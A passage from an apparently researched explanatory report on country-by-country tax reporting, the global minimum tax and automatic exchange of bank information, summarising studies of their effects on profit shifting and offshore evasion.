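The 22 without finished rules generally cannot fall back on local filing either, because it requires a reporting law. Some tax offices therefore still depend on exchange on request.

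### The American network and the gap with China

The United States has not signed the multilateral agreement. Its tax authority, the IRS, makes a separate arrangement with each partner after reviewing how the partner protects data. In March 2026 the IRS listed 56 partners. It had signed arrangements with 54 and was negotiating with France and Cyprus. Jamaica's arrangement, signed in 2017, still had no starting date.

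Most of the arrangements are based on double tax treaties. Fifteen are based on information agreements alone, including those with Brazil, Singapore and the Cayman Islands, and Croatia's is the only one that uses the Convention. An arrangement can lapse if the treaty it is based on ends. The United States, for example, ended its tax treaty with Hungary in January 2023. The two countries used one-off statements to cover the reports for 2021 and 2022, and signed a new arrangement in December 2024.

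France has never had an arrangement, but the two countries still exchange reports. Their tax authorities have issued seven joint statements promising to send each other the reports spontaneously, covering every financial year from 2016 to 2025. Germany used the same method for six years before its arrangement took effect in April 2023. In substance this is automatic exchange that the governments have to renew every year or two. It works when both countries want it to, but either can end it by not issuing the next statement.

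The threat of local filing, which American parent companies would rather avoid, seems to have encouraged some of the signatures. Turkey extended its filing deadlines, including the one for local filing, to June 2021 and signed with the United States that November. The Dominican Republic extended its own to January 2025 and signed in May. India signed in March 2019 and, according to a note in the IRS's table, will not require local filing. The dates do not prove that the threat sped up negotiations, since the governments may have postponed their deadlines because a deal was already close.

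South Africa and Mauritius are the United States' only African exchange partners. Nigeria was among the first to sign the multilateral agreement, but signing does not entitle it to reports from the United States, where more than a fifth of all reporting groups have their parent company. Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Viet Nam are also missing from the table.

The IRS lists no signed arrangement with China for exchanging country-by-country reports. It names countries with which it is still negotiating only if they consent, so the two governments could be in talks that the list doesn't show. China has signed the multilateral agreement, but the United States has not, so the agreement doesn't provide for exchange between them. The two countries have had a tax treaty since the 1980s that provides for exchange of information, so they lack only the competent authority arrangement.

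China and the United States have a tax treaty but no arrangement to exchange the reports, so the local filing rules would allow China to demand an American group's report from its Chinese subsidiary. The IRS cannot demand a Chinese group's report from its American subsidiary, because American rules require a report only from groups whose ultimate parent is American. It can ask the Chinese tax authorities about a particular Chinese group, but it does not receive the reports automatically.

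About 31% of the groups in the OECD's statistics for 2023 have American or Chinese parent companies, and the United States and China do not automatically exchange these groups' reports with each other.

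## Whether the reports have reduced profit shifting

Most studies find that the reports raised the tax rates of the large groups that file them, usually by one or two percentage points. There is much less evidence that the heaviest users of tax havens changed their behavior or that governments collected more money. Worldwide totals show no clear fall in profit shifting, but they are poor evidence because no comparable figures exist from before the reports.

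### Why a confidential form might change a company's behaviour

Researchers can rarely observe profit shifting directly, so most look at the effective tax rate, a whole group's tax divided by its profit before tax. The medicine group described earlier had an effective rate of 25% before it moved its patent and 9% afterwards. If the reports discourage such moves, the effective rates of groups that file them should rise compared with groups that don't.

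Tuinsma, De Witte and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Corporate Transparency on Tax Avoidance*, describe the choice a group faces. It weighs the tax it could save against the penalty if an authority detects the arrangement:

expected gain = (1 − p) × a × tax saved − p × penalty

Here p is the chance of detection, and a measures, from 0 to 1, how willing the company is to avoid tax. The reports raise p and change nothing else.

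Suppose the medicine group saves $32 million, the penalty would be $40 million, and the reports raise the chance of detection from 20% to 30%. If the group is fully willing to avoid tax (a = 1), its expected gain falls from $17.6 million to $10.4 million, so it continues. A more cautious group (a = 0.4) goes from an expected gain of $2.2 million to an expected loss of $3 million, so it stops. In this model the reports deter the groups in the middle, because the most determined groups continue anyway and the most cautious were never avoiding tax.

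Some economists doubted that the reports would do even this much. *The Impact of Country-by-Country Reporting on Corporate Tax Avoidance* (Hugger 2019) reviews their arguments. One was that tax authorities struggle mainly because transfer pricing rules are complex, which more information does not change. Another was that most tax planning uses gaps in the law, so an authority may see exactly what a company is doing and still have no case. A third was that companies compile the reports themselves, and earlier research on personal income tax had found self-reporting much less effective than reporting by third parties.

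### Comparing groups above and below €750 million

Researchers can test the effect because groups above the revenue threshold have to report and slightly smaller ones do not. Some studies use difference-in-differences, comparing how the tax rates of the two sets changed after 2016. Others use a regression discontinuity, comparing only groups close to the threshold to see whether the tax rate jumps there. The second method compares more similar companies, but it has far fewer of them and provides little evidence about much larger groups such as Apple or Nestlé.

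Joshi (2020), in *Does Private Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?*, used both methods on European groups and found that effective tax rates rose by one to two percentage points. She also found signs of less tax-motivated shifting between countries from 2018, but judged this effect limited so far.

Hugger compared 3,213 reporting groups with 7,870 smaller companies that had at least a quarter of the threshold revenue, using data from 98 countries between 2010 and 2018. He left out companies within 10% of the threshold and the very largest groups. Effective tax rates rose by 0.975 percentage points more among the reporting groups, whose average rate before the reform was 28.6%. He found no effect when he repeated the test with a false start date, a false threshold, and financial companies that the reform hardly affected, which makes it less likely that the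 method itself produced the result.

Hugger could not distinguish the effect from zero until 2018, when it reached 1.7 points. Authorities first exchanged the reports that year, so companies may have reacted to the exchange, or they may have needed two years to rearrange their affairs.

He also found that the effect was 1.8 points for groups whose parent had to file at home, and 0.2 points for groups that faced only local filing, where the report goes to a single authority and is not shared. This gap seems to show that the exchange matters more than the form, though part of it may be due to timing. The share of reporting groups that faced only local filing fell from over 40% in 2016, when few companies had reacted, to 7.5% by 2018, when more had. For American groups the effect was close to zero, perhaps because the American tax authority already received detailed information about their foreign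 subsidiaries.

Hugger also looked for profit shifting within groups, using the accounts of 58,314 subsidiaries in OECD countries. Before the reform, a subsidiary in a country with a tax rate ten points higher reported about one percentage point less profit relative to its assets. After the reform, that gap shrank by more than 40% among reporting groups. The share of group profit declared in high-tax countries also rose, but this result disappeared when he counted only subsidiaries outside the parent's own country. The database includes few subsidiaries in zero-tax territories, where shifted profit often ends up.

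Tuinsma and colleagues estimated a much larger effect. They used a regression discontinuity on groups based in the European Union, excluding banks and extractive companies, and found that effective tax rates were five to six percentage points higher just above the reporting threshold than just below it. The estimate uses 760 observations of groups within about €184 million of the threshold. In the simplest version of the calculation, the confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to more than eleven points, and it narrows only when the calculation allows for fixed differences between countries, industries and companies.

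The more useful part of their work is a comparison of four kinds of group, which fits their model fairly well:

| Effective tax rate before 2016 | Subsidiaries in tax havens | Change in rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median | No | −0.8 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Above the median | Yes | −0.5 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Below the median | No | +6.2 |
| Below the median | Yes | +1.6 (weakly significant) |

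As expected, groups that already paid high tax rates did not react. Low-rate groups with subsidiaries in tax havens, the main reason for creating the reports, raised their rates by only about a quarter as much as low-rate groups without such subsidiaries. The average of the four changes, weighted by number of observations, is about 1.7 points, much closer to Joshi's and Hugger's results than to the headline figure of six points. One to two points is therefore probably a better estimate of the typical effect.

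Hugger found the opposite pattern among the most aggressive companies. Those with the lowest tax rates in 2014 had the largest increases. But he did not separately measure how rates changed for low-rate companies in the comparison group. A one-off deduction can lower a company's rate for a single year, and the return to normal the next year would look like a reaction to the reports. He also did not sort companies by whether they used tax havens. Tuinsma and colleagues provide more direct evidence on haven use, though each of their four groups has fewer than 200 observations.

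### Higher tax rates without more tax

If reporting groups pay a higher rate on the same profit, governments should collect more tax. Hugger calculated that a one-percentage-point rise in the rate should bring OECD countries about €28 billion a year, but he found no such increase. Tax paid as a share of assets did not change, and tax payments grew more slowly among reporting groups than among smaller companies, mainly in 2016.

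A group's effective tax rate can rise while its tax payment stays the same if its profit falls. A group with €100 million of profit and an effective rate of 28.6% pays €28.6 million. At 29.6%, it pays the same amount on €96.6 million. In Hugger's study, the reporting groups' revenue and pre-tax profit did grow more slowly than the comparison group's after 2016, and the reporting groups invested less relative to their assets. They also borrowed more, and interest payments reduce taxable profit.

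Some groups may have prepared by recording losses in advance, since a company can usually set old losses against later profits. The share of reporting groups making a loss rose from about 10.5% in 2012–2014 to 13.3% in 2015, the year before the rules took effect, and then fell again. Hugger does not regard this as conclusive, and a single bad year for business could produce the same pattern.

*Tax Compliance of Multinationals and Industry Concentration in the European Union* (Bajgar, Janský and Tuinsma, 2025), a working paper from the research institute EU Tax Observatory, offers an explanation for the slower growth. In its model, a lower tax rate alone does not make a company sell more, because the price that maximizes profit before tax also maximizes it after tax. But profit shifting can increase sales by making an input cheaper.

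Suppose a manufacturer taxed at 25% buys a component from a sister company taxed at 5%. The component is worth €10, but the sister company charges €14. This moves €4 of profit and saves the group €0.80 in tax. If arranging and defending the price costs €0.20, the group gains €0.60 after tax, equivalent to €0.80 before tax at 25%. The group therefore acts as if the component cost €9.20, so it charges customers less and sells more than a domestic rival paying €10. If the group gives up the arrangement because of the reports, its effective cost rises to €10 and its sales fall.

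The paper's figures are consistent with this. Reporting groups' sales fell by 5% compared with other groups in the same countries and industries, and the effect grew over several years. Each one-percentage-point rise in the effective tax rate was associated with 1.8% lower sales. In industries where the leading companies had to report, the four largest companies lost about two percentage points of market share.

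If profit fell in proportion to sales, a 5% drop would cancel a rise in the tax rate of about one and a half points, which would explain Hugger's puzzle. But the true fall is likely to be smaller than 5%, because some of the lost sales probably went to smaller rivals in the comparison group. Each of those sales widens the gap twice, once as a loss for the larger firms and once as a gain for the comparison group.

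This also means governments may have gained more than the reporting groups' payments suggest, because a domestic company that wins the customer pays tax at home on the profit. None of these studies totals that effect. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and one of its authors works for the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns for country-by-country reporting.

### Moving staff and buildings to match the profit

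A group whose country-by-country report contains a suspicious entry can respond by shifting profit to the countries where its staff work, or by moving staff to the countries where it reports profit. De Simone and Olbert (2021), in *Real Effects of Private Country-by-Country Disclosure*, found signs that groups were moving staff.

They studied the European subsidiaries of multinational groups from 2012 to 2018, looking closely at six countries that other governments had blacklisted for preferential tax regimes: Switzerland, Cyprus, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta and the Netherlands. In these countries, tangible assets as a share of all assets rose by about two percentage points more among subsidiaries of reporting groups than among those of smaller groups, and staff spending grew by about five percentage points more. The differences were roughly €14–16 million of tangible assets and €4.6 million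 of labour costs per subsidiary. The increases elsewhere in Europe were smaller.

The study found no change in the groups' total investment, so the extra assets in low-tax countries probably replaced investment elsewhere. The shift was larger among groups that had avoided more tax before the reform. Reporting groups' investment also became less responsive to business opportunities, which suggests that tax considerations led some of them to invest where opportunities were weaker.

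At the same time, the groups cut the number of subsidiaries in tax havens and worldwide, especially at the lower levels of their ownership structures. Some of these subsidiaries were probably dormant. Closing them makes the second table of the form shorter and less suspicious but may not move any profit.

If the reports were meant to bring profit and real activity together, a new office in Dublin meets that aim. But a high-tax country that hoped to recover the profit is worse off than if the company had not reacted, because it has also lost some of the jobs. De Simone and Olbert warn that this could push governments to cut their tax rates to keep investment.

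Hugger found that reporting groups invested less than others, which is hard to reconcile with the other study's finding that total investment did not change. The two studies use different samples and measures, so neither refutes the other. Both found that the reports affected more than bookkeeping.

### Staying below the threshold

A group can also avoid the form by keeping its revenue under €750 million, for example by postponing a sale until January, holding back an expansion, selling a division or splitting in two. Hugger compared the number of companies with revenue between 90% and 100% of the threshold before and after the reform, and found an excess of 5.7% in 2016, 11.2% in 2017 and 21% in 2018. The 2018 excess amounts to about 50 companies, on top of the 235 or so that had been in that range in an average year.

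The excess of companies just below the reporting threshold was largest among those with the most to hide. It was about 20% among companies with low effective tax rates and 4% among those with high rates. It was also about five times larger for private companies, which publish less, than for listed ones. In 2017, almost 31% of the companies just below the threshold had been above it the year before, compared with less than 19% before the reform.

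Part of the excess may be due to company growth. Hugger followed the same 8,542 companies throughout, and the median one had revenue of about three-quarters of the threshold, so more of them would approach it as they grew. The number just above the threshold also rose, by about 8% over 2016–2018, compared with nearly 13% just below. Hugger suggests that the companies just above had tried to stay below and failed. His other tests, which look for a break in the distribution at the threshold, do not depend on growth and also point to avoidance.

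Joshi, De Simone and Olbert, and Tuinsma and colleagues found no such clustering among groups in Europe. Tuinsma and colleagues suggest that Hugger found it because he included companies outside Europe and companies that may not be multinationals. Including companies outside Europe does not explain the disagreement, because his result was stronger inside the EU (38%) than elsewhere (7%). Including companies that may not be multinationals may explain it, because Hugger kept companies with no known foreign subsidiary, assuming that most of them had one that the database had missed.

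Even on his figures, 50 companies are few compared with the more than 9,000 groups that file. But they have the strongest reason to avoid filing, and the tax authorities receive no report that would reveal them.

### Where multinationals book their profits

The studies of individual companies mostly stop in 2018. The main source for later years is the OECD's *Country-by-country reporting statistics* (2026), which add up the reports for 2023. The table covers only what groups do outside their home countries, and its columns do not include low-income countries or figures that governments supplied only for whole regions.

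| Share of multinationals' foreign activity, 2023 | High-income countries | Middle-income countries | Investment hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 30% | 28% | 25% |
| Employees | 36% | 44% | 6% |
| Tangible assets | 41% | 30% | 15% |
| Tax accrued | 44% | 29% | 14% |

The 29 investment hubs had a quarter of the profit but one in seventeen of the employees. Their share of tangible assets was closer to their share of profit, partly because some hubs have real ports, factories and data centres. Tax per dollar of profit in the hubs was a little under 40% of that in high-income countries.

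These figures probably exaggerate the mismatch, because groups can count the same profit twice when one of their companies pays a dividend to another. The double counting is likely to be largest in hubs, where holding shares is by far the most common company activity. It also makes tax rates in hubs look lower, because many countries do not tax dividends between related companies.

Comparing years is even harder. Only 26 jurisdictions supplied statistics for 2016, compared with 60 for 2023, and the OECD warns especially against comparisons with the first year. Each jurisdiction that joins adds multinational groups with a different mix of business. Profits also jumped in 2021 with inflation and the recovery from the pandemic, and 2023 was another unusual year. With those warnings, the OECD reports that some signs of mismatch between where groups report profits and where they do business have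 increased slightly in recent years but remain below earlier peaks.

The statistics cannot show how much the reports have reduced profit shifting, because they come from the reports themselves and nobody collected the same figures before 2016. They do show that after seven years of reporting, there was still a large mismatch between where companies reported profits and where they did business.

Independent estimates of profit shifting are also large. The EU Tax Observatory's *Advancing tax transparency 2024* (2024) estimates that multinationals shifted $1 trillion to tax havens in 2022, or 35% of all the profit they booked outside their home countries. Soffe and Incerti's *Anticipatory Effects of Corporate Tax Shaming* (2026) cites another recent estimate of about $850 billion a year. The difference between the two does not mean that shifting grew, because they come from different research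 teams. Both are consistent with the OECD's older figure of $100–240 billion, which measures lost tax rather than shifted profit. If shifted profit is taxed at a rate about 20 percentage points lower, governments lose $200 billion in tax on $1 trillion of it.

Bajgar and colleagues cite research finding that multinationals' tax avoidance grew substantially over the long run. It might have grown faster without the reports. If the reports raised the tax rates of some thousands of groups by one or two percentage points, the effect would be hard to see in a total this large and uncertain.

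### Reports that anyone can read

Tax Justice Network and other campaigners have long argued that confidential reports are too weak because companies have no reason to fear embarrassment. The European Union has tried public reporting with banks, which since 2014 have had to publish their turnover, profit, tax and staff for each country, whatever their size.

Researchers have mostly found that the banks' effective tax rates rose. Hugger cites an estimated rise of 2.5 percentage points, mainly among banks with subsidiaries in tax havens, and Soffe and Incerti cite another of 3.6 points. Both estimates are larger than the effect of the confidential reports on other companies. But banks differ from manufacturers, and they were under unusual public scrutiny after the financial crisis. Publication also gave tax officials new information, so researchers cannot tell from these studies how much of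 the rise came from embarrassment.

Joshi and two co-authors found that European banks shifted less profit through their financial subsidiaries and more through their non-financial ones, which the rule did not cover. Overall, the banks did not clearly avoid less tax. Action 13 reduces this problem because it covers the whole group.

The EU's 2021 directive extends publication to other industries, and about 6,000 multinationals should publish their figures for the first time by the end of 2026. Soffe and Incerti used data on listed companies based in Europe from 2019 to 2023 to test whether the prospect of publication had already changed companies' behaviour. They found no effect across all industries, but large energy, utility and property companies raised the share of profit they paid in tax by five to eight percentage points more than smaller companies did. The change was concentrated among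 companies with ratings for their environmental and social conduct, which Soffe and Incerti take as a sign that a company cares about its reputation.

The directive exempts banks because they already publish country-by-country reports, and after 2021 large banks reduced their effective tax rates by more than seven percentage points. Soffe and Incerti think this happened because campaigners and journalists turned their attention to other industries. Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, no longer runs its website tracking the taxes of Europe's largest banks.

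A finding that appears only in some industries, when the overall result was zero, deserves some caution. Energy prices soared in 2022, and several European governments put special taxes on energy companies' profits, which could have raised their tax rates regardless of the directive. Rising interest rates increased banks' profits at about the same time, and tax payments often lag behind profits. Comparing large and small companies within each industry removes some of these effects, but not those that mainly hit the largest companies. A better test will be possible when several years of published reports are available.

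In 2015 Australia began publishing some tax-return figures, including income and tax payable, for companies above a certain income. Researchers found an unusual number of companies just below that threshold too. According to Tuinsma and colleagues, the government announced in October 2022 that it would also publish country-by-country reports for individual companies from 2023. The Treasury was still consulting on the rules in 2024.

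De Simone and Olbert doubt that publication is necessary, because companies reacted strongly to confidential reports, and they fear it could push more investment to low-tax countries. Tuinsma and colleagues conclude that publication is worth trying because confidential reports hardly affected the most aggressive groups. The evidence on banks gives some support to Tuinsma and colleagues, but only where the duty to publish covers the whole group.

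### A minimum tax for the same companies

In October 2021, more than 135 countries agreed on a global minimum tax of 15%. The reports only help officials find low-taxed profit, while the minimum tax reduces the gain from shifting profit to low-tax countries. The tax applies to groups with revenue of at least €750 million, the same threshold as the reports.

The hearing-aid group described earlier has €180 million of profit in Hub, taxed at 5%. Reaching the 15% minimum would take a further 10%, or €18 million, ignoring a small allowance for local wages and assets. Deloitte's *Tax News & Views* (2026) describes three rules that decide which country collects this money. Hub can collect it through a domestic top-up tax. If Hub does not, the parent's country, Home, can collect it under the income inclusion rule. If Home has not adopted that rule, the undertaxed profits rule lets other countries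 where the group operates, such as Works, collect it.

The design gives Hub a good reason to act, because the group will have to pay anyway and Hub could collect the money itself. It reduces the motive for profit shifting but does not remove it. Moving €1 million of profit from Home, where it is taxed at 25%, to Hub used to save the group €200,000 and would still save €100,000.

The full calculation is complicated, so the countries allowed a temporary safe harbour, a simplified test in which a group can use its country-by-country figures to show that it owes no top-up in a country. Officials still may not calculate an ordinary tax bill from these figures, but the figures can now determine whether a group has to make the full minimum tax calculation. A group therefore has more reason to get them right, and perhaps also to present them favourably. In January 2026 governments extended the safe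 harbour by a year, according to EY.

That extension was a small part of a larger package. Under President Trump, the United States had withdrawn its support for the minimum tax, and in June 2025 the G7 countries agreed to leave American groups out of much of it. According to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026), the justification was the strength of America's own taxes on domestic and foreign profits. The Inclusive Framework adopted the package on 5 January 2026. EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026) reports that groups with an American parent are exempt from the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule for financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026.

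The exemption applies only if the parent's country has a qualifying tax system, and the United States was the only country recognised on the day of the agreement, according to Alvarez & Marsal (2026). American groups remain subject to domestic top-up taxes, so Hub could still charge the hearing-aid group the €18 million if it were American. If Hub chose not to, neither Works nor any other foreign government could collect the money under the two rules, and only American tax would apply. Hub would therefore have less reason to charge American groups the top-up.

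The package does not release American groups from filing country-by-country reports, so foreign officials with an exchange arrangement will still see profit they can no longer tax under the minimum tax. The Irish government's *OECD Side-by-Side Agreement Statement* (2026) says the Inclusive Framework will review the arrangement in 2029.

The minimum tax will also make the effect of the reports harder to measure. Until 2023, researchers could reasonably attribute a difference between groups just above and just below €750 million to the reports, because few other rules used that threshold. Since then, many of the same groups have faced the minimum tax, and from 2026 thousands of them must also publish figures in the EU.

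## What automatic exchange did to hidden bank accounts

Governments exchange country-by-country reports, but each multinational group still fills in its own. In the same years, governments built a second system for individuals' foreign bank accounts, in which the bank reports on its customer. Economists call this third-party reporting. A similar arrangement for computing would have cloud companies report on the developers that rent their chips.

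Within one country, third-party reporting works very well. *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026) cites a Danish audit study which found that people evaded tax on less than 1% of the income that employers, banks and others had already reported to the tax office. For self-employment income, which people mostly report themselves, the rate is around 40%. An employer or bank that misreports risks an audit and a penalty, while the tax saving goes to somebody else. But a customer's tax office cannot audit or fine a bank in another country.

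### Exchange on request

Suppose a Danish dentist has $1 million in a Swiss bank, earning 4% a year. She owes Denmark almost $20,000 a year in tax on that income, since wealthy Danes pay close to 50% on interest and dividends. A Danish bank would report the income to the tax office, but before automatic exchange a Swiss bank would not, so the office depended on her to declare it.

In April 2009 the G20 countries threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to exchange bank information on request. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year, and the G20 declared that the era of bank secrecy was over. But a tax official requesting information had to name a taxpayer and give grounds for suspecting them. Between 2006 and 2010 the United States made only 894 requests under its more than 80 tax treaties, although one Swiss bank had admitted in 2008 to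 having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

Those figures appear in *The End of Bank Secrecy* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014), which also tested what the treaties did. The paper uses confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements, which collects statistics on banks worldwide. The data show the deposits that residents of each country held in 13 havens each quarter from late 2003 to mid-2011. After a country signed a treaty with a haven, its residents' deposits there fell by about 11%, while their deposits in havens without such a treaty rose. Total deposits in all havens were the same two years after the crackdown began as at the start.

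Secret recordings made one case public. After France and Switzerland agreed to exchange information in 2009, one of France's richest people and her wealth manager discussed two undeclared Swiss accounts worth $160 million. He suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, which had no such agreement with France. Havens had little reason to prevent such moves, because each needed only 12 treaties to satisfy the G20. Almost a third of the treaties havens signed in 2009 were with other havens.

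The 11% may understate evaders' reaction, because the deposit figures include money belonging to companies that were not hiding it from tax authorities. The figures also count a Swiss account held by a Panamanian company as Panamanian, regardless of who owns the company.

### FATCA and the Common Reporting Standard

The United States had meanwhile found a way to pressure the banks themselves. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), passed in March 2010, requires foreign financial institutions to identify their American customers and report on their accounts every year. If an institution refuses, anyone paying it income from American sources must withhold 30% for the American tax authority. Few international banks can do without American shares and bonds, and almost all agreed to report. The first reports arrived in 2015. Those for 2018 covered roughly $4 trillion, according to *When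 Bankers Become Informants* (Bomare and Collin, 2025).

The G20 endorsed automatic exchange as a global standard in September 2013, and the OECD wrote the rules, the Common Reporting Standard, the following year. No withholding tax enforces the standard. Each government requires its own banks to report, then sends the records abroad under agreements much like those for country-by-country reports. A few countries began exchanging in 2017, and most, including Switzerland, in 2018. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello 2026), a review for the EU Tax Observatory, counts 125 participating tax administrations in 2025 and puts the wealth they reported in 2022 at €12.6 trillion. Bomare and Collin give the same number in dollars.

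Suppose the dentist now holds her Swiss account through a company in the British Virgin Islands. The bank has to decide whether the company is active or passive. It is passive if at least half its income comes from sources such as interest, dividends and rent, or at least half its assets produce that kind of income. If the company is passive, the bank must identify its controlling persons, the people who ultimately own or run it, and record where they are resident for tax. An active company, such as a furniture maker, does not have to name its owners.

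Every year the bank gives the Swiss tax authority the account's balance, interest, dividends and proceeds from sales. The Swiss authority sends the record to the British Virgin Islands, where the company is resident, and to Denmark, where the dentist is resident. Danish officials use her taxpayer number, name, birth date and address to match the record to her.

### Deposits in tax havens

Most early studies of the new system also used deposit statistics. The OECD working paper *Exchange of Information and Bank Deposits in International Financial Centres* (O'Reilly, Parra Ramirez and Stemmer, 2019) found that foreigners' deposits in these centres peaked at $1.7 trillion in mid-2008 and fell by $410 billion, or 24%, by early 2019. More than half of the fall had happened by mid-2011, years before automatic exchange began, so the total is weak evidence of the Common Reporting Standard's effect.

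Comparing pairs of countries is more useful. When a financial centre started automatic exchange with another country, deposits from that country fell by an average of 22%, or about 17% after allowing for FATCA. Exchange on request had been associated with a fall of only 9–10%. O'Reilly and colleagues found no similar decline in deposits in countries that are not financial centres, which suggests that hidden money accounts for at least part of the fall. But they could not establish how much of it was due to less tax evasion, less profit shifting by companies, or reasons unrelated to tax.

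Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, estimated a smaller fall of 11.5%. According to the EU Tax Observatory's *Cross-border tax evasion after the Common Reporting Standard*, the study compared deposits in havens with deposits elsewhere between 2014 and 2017. Switzerland and most other countries did not start exchanging information until 2018, so the study covers only the earliest reactions.

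Deposits are a poor measure of evasion. If the dentist took her money out and bought a flat in London without telling the tax office, deposits would fall even though her wealth was still hidden. If she left the money in Switzerland and began to declare it, deposits would not change. Parrinello reports that total offshore financial wealth has not fallen since the standard came in. To find out how much of it tax offices now knew about, researchers needed the banks' reports.

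### The Danish records

Boas and colleagues obtained every report that foreign banks sent to Denmark from 2016 to 2019, about 650,000 a year. They matched these to tax returns, records of household wealth and international bank transfers for the whole population. The transfer records let them see money returning to Denmark before the first reports arrived.

A study compared what Danes received from their own accounts in havens with what they received from other people's accounts there, such as wages and fees. The two rose and fell together from 2005 to 2012. From 2013, when governments announced the new system, transfers from people's own accounts grew much faster, and the gap eventually reached about 150%. Almost all the extra money went to the richest 1% of Danes. The wealth that Danish institutions reported for these people rose one for one with the transfers, but the foreign wealth these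 people had declared did not fall, so they had evidently been hiding the money they brought home. Three years later they were paying about 2.2 kroner more income tax a year for every 100 kroner they had brought home.

Other people left their money abroad and began to declare it. The number of Danes declaring foreign financial income rose from about 15,000 in 2015 to almost 50,000 in 2020. Most of the new declarations were small, and there was no clear change among people with more than 100,000 kroner (about $16,000) of foreign income.

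In an audit experiment, Boas and colleagues and the tax authority identified 3,655 people whose banks had reported at least 5,000 kroner more foreign income than the customers had. The authority audited 543 of them, and from these audits the researchers estimated that 78% of the 3,655 had underdeclared. Among the 100 people with the largest gaps, only about 45% had. Some of the other gaps arose because banks had sent the wrong amount or currency, or because taxpayers had put the income in the wrong box.

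To combine the results, Boas and colleagues estimated that without automatic exchange, Danes would have had 30.1 billion kroner hidden in foreign accounts in their own names:

| What happened to the money | Billion kroner | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Owners brought it back to Denmark | 13.2 | 44% |
| Owners left it abroad and declared it | 6.0 | 20% |
| Owners did not declare it, but the tax office could now find it | 3.6 | 12% |
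| It remained hidden | 7.3 | 24% |

The first three rows add up to 76%, but the audits recovered only about 30% of the money in the third row, so the share that has become compliant is 67%. Boas and colleagues put the effect at about 70%, with a range of 56% to 95%.

The 30.1 billion is the least certain number, because nobody can observe what people would have hidden under different rules. Boas and colleagues checked it by projecting forward a 2007 estimate of hidden Danish wealth based on international investment statistics, and got 27.2 billion. The two methods use separate data, so this is a fairly strong check.

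The evidence is thinner for the 46% of reported household wealth that Danes held through companies. Transfers to Denmark from accounts whose owner on paper was in another haven rose by about 500% relative to the comparison group, so some of these people reacted strongly. But the researchers could not see transfers between companies or whether the companies had begun to declare more income.

### Results from other countries

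Denmark has a well-funded tax authority and, for a rich country, little offshore wealth. *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange*, a summary of the Danish research from the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation, warns that developing countries with less capacity to process the reports may benefit less. Boas and colleagues cite three newer working papers that use bank reports in France, South Africa and Colombia, and say all three point to large improvements.

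Parrinello describes the Danish result as a fall in untaxed offshore wealth by a factor of three. Before the reforms, owners did not declare more than 90% of the world's offshore financial wealth, so a similar fall everywhere would leave roughly 30% undeclared. But no one has measured a worldwide fall directly, and the EU Tax Observatory's global figures are scenarios based on the Danish case.

The average country may have done worse. Preliminary work by the observatory's researchers found that havens report about 40% less wealth than independent estimates indicate they hold. Another study that Parrinello cites found that people brought home up to 73% more money where havens enforced the rules strictly, but that the standard had no visible effect where enforcement was weak. If that is right, a country's gains depend partly on which havens its residents used.

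### The United States, property and crypto-assets

The United States receives reports from banks all over the world but has not joined the Common Reporting Standard. It sends some information to other governments under FATCA agreements, but less than the standard would require. Its reports to Denmark, for example, include interest and dividends but not account balances. If the dentist moved her money to an American account and bought shares that pay no dividend, Danish officials might not learn how much she had there.

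Casi and colleagues found that the United States was becoming an attractive place for foreign deposits. Boas and colleagues are less worried, because they treat FATCA and the standard as one system and see no obvious gap in it, since every large offshore centre takes part. Parrinello calls the United States the world's largest financial centre. If so, its absence from the standard is a large gap, even with Switzerland and Singapore taking part.

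The standard also leaves out some kinds of wealth, including real estate. Parrinello cites research finding that about 9% (some $45 billion) of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016 went into British property. That share is small, but the money left the reporting system entirely, and part of it would have counted as a success in the deposit studies.

People can also change the country to which the bank reports. Some governments sell citizenship, in a few cases for as little as $100,000. The dentist could show her bank a new passport and claim to live in the country that issued it, and the bank would send its report there. After countries began selling citizenship, bank deposits in havens recorded as coming from those countries rose by about 50%, according to a study that Parrinello cites, though probably few of the new depositors had moved there.

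The OECD is extending automatic exchange to two of the missing assets, crypto-assets and real estate. Under the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework, businesses such as crypto exchanges and wallet providers must identify their users and report those users' holdings and transactions. Parrinello counts 75 countries that had committed to it by January 2026, compared with 50 for the separate agreement on real estate. He expects both to take effect in 2027 and the first exchanges to follow in 2028, if countries pass the necessary laws in time. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, crypto providers have had to collect the data since January 2026, for exchange in 2027. It is too early for evidence on whether the crypto framework works.

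Under the crypto framework, businesses report on their customers, which is the feature that made the bank reports useful. The framework will probably have difficulty covering people who hold crypto-assets without a provider. The real estate agreement has no such third party. Governments will exchange whatever "readily available" information they already have about foreign owners, and the quality of land registers varies widely.

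### When the bank stops being a third party

Bomare and Collin studied leaked records of some 4,500 customers and 37,000 accounts at a bank in the Isle of Man, a self-governing British territory. The bank reported almost every customer who held money in their own name. It already had these customers' identities on file, as anti-money-laundering rules required, and it had little to gain from not reporting them.

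For 81% of the wealth belonging to residents of countries in the exchange system, the duty to report fell on a firm between the bank and the owner, such as an investment adviser or trust company, rather than on the bank. The rules allow this because such firms also count as financial institutions. They are often small and have less reputation to lose than a bank. In some cases the customer controls the firm.

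The dentist could arrange this fairly easily by having her company in the British Virgin Islands hire an outside manager for part of its investments. The company can then qualify as a financial institution itself. In that case, the Swiss bank no longer has to report the account, and the company must report on its owner instead. Denmark would again be relying on what the dentist chose to tell it, though the report would appear to come from a third party.

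The bank remained responsible for the other 19% of the wealth. Of that share, it reported about half, and 32% escaped reporting through gaps in the rules, such as an exemption for older company accounts with balances below $250,000. Bomare and Collin thought the remaining 18% was reportable, although the bank may have had information that they lacked. The bank itself therefore reported a little under a tenth of the wealth that residents of participating countries kept there. The leak does not show how much the intermediaries reported.

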